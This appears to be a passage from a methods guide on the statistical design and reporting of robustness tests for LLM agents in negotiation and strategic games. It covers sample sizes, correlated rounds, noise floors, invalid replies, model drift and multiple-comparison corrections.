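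Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, examined combinations of environment and opponent in a shooting game and a racing game. For each pair, he estimated the player's regret, which is the gap between its result and the best possible one. He marked the worst pair separately from the environment and the opponent with the highest average regret, because the worst pair may include neither.

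The prompt can also change what an adversary achieves. When Garcia Segura and colleagues gave their shaper and learner the payoffs in a table, the shaper still succeeded in all three games. With another prompt that switched the order, some training runs left the players' behavior unchanged. A tester who had used only the second prompt might have mistaken a failure of training for robustness.

Two sets of training data, 12 prompts, five suppliers and two budgets make 240 combinations. Playing five games with each of the four trained copies gives 20 games per combination and 4,800 in total. The comparison between budgets can use 2,400 games per budget. The 20 games for each combination serve only to identify suspicious combinations that need more games.

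Interactions between factors take many games to measure. Comparing friendly with neutral wording takes two groups of games. Testing whether that difference depends on the supplier takes four groups, and each must be twice as large to detect an effect of the same size, so the test needs four times as many games in total.

### How many games are enough

Suppose an agent cooperates in half of its games under one prompt and 60% under another. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level, the tester needs *n* independent games under each prompt, where

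*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 385

The number 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance. Detecting a difference half as large, between 50% and 55%, would take about 1,560 games per prompt.

Small samples limit what a tester can conclude. Pechon-Elkins and Chun calculate, using a conservative formula, that a tester needs 356 games between two models to detect a small skill gap, where one model wins 57% of games. They had 10 to 18 games for each pair, so they make no claims about individual pairs.

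Testers can need fewer games if they give two agents the same budgets and hidden minimums and analyze the difference between the agents' gains in each game. If the gains have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, this pairing halves the variance of the difference. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the reduction in this case as a third, but his formula implies a half.

Rounds of the same game provide less evidence than an equal number of independent decisions, because a player who cooperates in one round is likely to cooperate in the next. If any two rounds of a game have a correlation of *ρ*, a game of *m* rounds provides as much evidence as *m*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent decisions. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) used 40 games of ten rounds, or 400 decisions, for each setting. If those decisions were independent, they would be enough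 to distinguish a cooperation rate of 50% from one of 60%. With a correlation of 0.5, they provide only as much evidence as about 73 independent decisions, and the tester would need about 212 games per setting.

One remedy is to treat each game as a single unit in the analysis. *A Push Down the Mountain* (2026) tested whether a trading agent would go along with another bank's requests. It used 240 requests across 40 episodes and calculated uncertainty intervals by repeatedly drawing whole episodes at random. The six requests came in the same order in every episode, so the results could not show whether the effect of framing faded over time or the later requests were harder to accept. Randomizing the order would have separated these explanations.

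Prompts and training runs are samples too. Forty prompts with ten games each give more information about how the agent handles wording in general than four prompts with 100 games each. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) similarly recommends adding more tasks before more repetitions. Likewise, four trained copies provide only four observations of a data set's effect, however many games each copy plays.

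Lowering the temperature is a poor way to reduce the number of games a test needs. In one of Miller's examples, a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more likely answer. The variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4, which cancels the gain from removing the variation between repeated answers to the same question. In a game, a lower temperature also changes the mixed strategy that the tester wants to measure. It also does not guarantee identical runs, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out for coding tests.

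### A noise floor for the robustness score

Even a perfectly invariant agent will rarely get a robustness score of exactly 1. Suppose it chooses between two actions and takes one with probability *p* under every prompt. In two samples of *N* replies each, the squared difference between the observed shares averages 2*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*. For small differences, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is roughly the squared difference divided by 8*p*(1 − *p*), so the divergence averages about 1/(4*N*). Dividing by log 2 gives an average loss in score of about 0.36/*N*.

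The loss grows with the number of prompts, because the score uses the most different pair. These are approximate average scores for an agent that always chooses between two actions with equal probability:

| Number of prompts | 20 replies per prompt | 300 replies per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 40 | 0.83 | 0.99 |

A score of 0.83 could therefore be evidence of a wording effect in one test and the result of chance in another. To find which scores chance alone would produce, the tester pools the replies, reassigns them to the prompts at random and recalculates the score, repeating this several thousand times. If each game contains several replies, the tester should reassign whole games rather than individual replies. The actual score is evidence of a wording effect only if it is lower than nearly all of the shuffled scores.

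*Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026) used a similar method to check whether a change of framing affected some agents more than others. The effects for 15 agents ranged from a loss of $18.10 to a gain of $8.70, but these differences were about as large as chance alone would produce. The spread of the effects was $7.75, and shuffling the labels 10,000 times produced an average spread of $7.68.

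### Threats to validity and their controls

Invalid replies can ruin a test without anyone noticing. Pechon-Elkins and Chun had to correct their first release because some models used up a 1,024-token limit on hidden reasoning and returned nothing, and the software replaced the missing answers with fixed moves. In the bluffing game, this happened in 1,274 of Kimi K2's 1,280 turns. Wins against models that had failed to answer raised the other models' ratings by 43 to 176 points. In an auction, the substitute was the equilibrium bid, so a model that returned nothing appeared to bid perfectly rationally.

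The tester should save every raw reply, put invalid ones in their own category and never fill in a move. Dong and colleagues dropped replies they could not interpret, which can distort a comparison if one wording produces more of them. The tester should calculate the results twice, once without the invalid replies and once counting them as missed deals. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) similarly reports how much scores vary with and without failed attempts. The tester should also count connection errors separately. In *Receiver Decides*, the largest negative effect came from a model whose requests failed under one framing, which ended all of those games on the first turn.

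A company that hosts a model may change it during the test. Huang and colleagues tested three versions of GPT-3.5, and the score in the Diner's Dilemma was 67.0 for the oldest, 1.4 for the next and 2.8 for the newest. If a tester had run one prompt before such a change and another after it, the difference would have looked like an effect of wording. Testers can prevent this by using a dated version of the model and playing all conditions in random order. They can also detect an unannounced change by repeating a fixed set of games at the beginning, middle and end of the test.

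When a language model plays the supplier, its own habits affect the result. When Liang and Xu matched the strongest models of different companies, swapping which one was the seller changed the split of the gain by 7 to 18 percentage points. An agent's result against one such supplier may therefore depend as much on the supplier as on the agent. The main comparisons should use programs that set their own prices, with language models from at least two families as an additional test.

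Even in a new test, the agent may rely on general advice it has learned, such as "open low". Drawing fresh budgets and minimums prevents it from recalling exact answers, and the tester can also add a rule that reverses the usual advice. For example, if the company loses $30 whenever it fails to get the part, an offer of $60 in the $100 game gains only $16.67 on average, while $80 still gains $20. An agent that keeps offering $60 has not taken the new rule into account.

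Averages can hide severe failures. GPT-3.5's overall score across eight games rose from 42.7 to 45.1 even though its score in the Diner's Dilemma fell from 67.0 to 1.4. The lowest of many noisy averages is also misleading, because some will be low by chance. If an agent had a 50% chance of a deal in each of 240 combinations and played 20 games per combination, its lowest deal rate would typically be about 20%. The tester should replay the worst combinations with about 400 new games each and report only the new results as the worst case.

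Running 240 separate tests at the 5% level would also produce about 12 false alarms. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, offers Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence from each test when there are many. The library applies the correction to every comparison, so a tester cannot leave out unfavorable ones.

An agent may look strong because the adversary is weak. To check the adversary, the tester can train it in the same way against a buyer with a planted flaw, such as one that pays its full budget after three refusals. If the adversary fails to exploit that flaw, its failure against the real agent is little evidence that the agent is robust. The tester should also plot the adversary's winnings against its training time, since a curve that is still rising means training stopped too early. As a further check, the tester can use several adversaries trained with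 different methods.

### What to report

The figures in the last column are invented.

| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model and date | Exact version, settings, and dates of the first and last games | Version of 1 September 2026, temperature 1, played 5–12 September |
| Training data | The data sets and the number of copies trained on each | Four copies on varied deals, four on skewed deals |
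| Prompts | Number, differences, held-out prompts, and robustness score with its noise floor | 12 prompts, 6 held out; score 0.81, shuffled replies 0.96–0.98 |
| Invalid replies | Overall share and highest share in any combination | 0.4% overall, at most 2% |
| Opponent access and training budget | What the adversary could observe, how long it trained, and whether it was still improving | Saw only offers and messages; 50,000 games, no improvement in the last 20,000 |
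| Average and worst case | Average gain, and the gain in the worst combination after a replay | $19 on average; $4 with friendly wording and the adversary, in 400 new games |
| Loss relative to the best possible result | The gap to what any player could have earned, and how the tester found that figure | $8 on average, by exact calculation or a rival buyer; at least $9 in the worst combination, where a rival buyer earned $13 |
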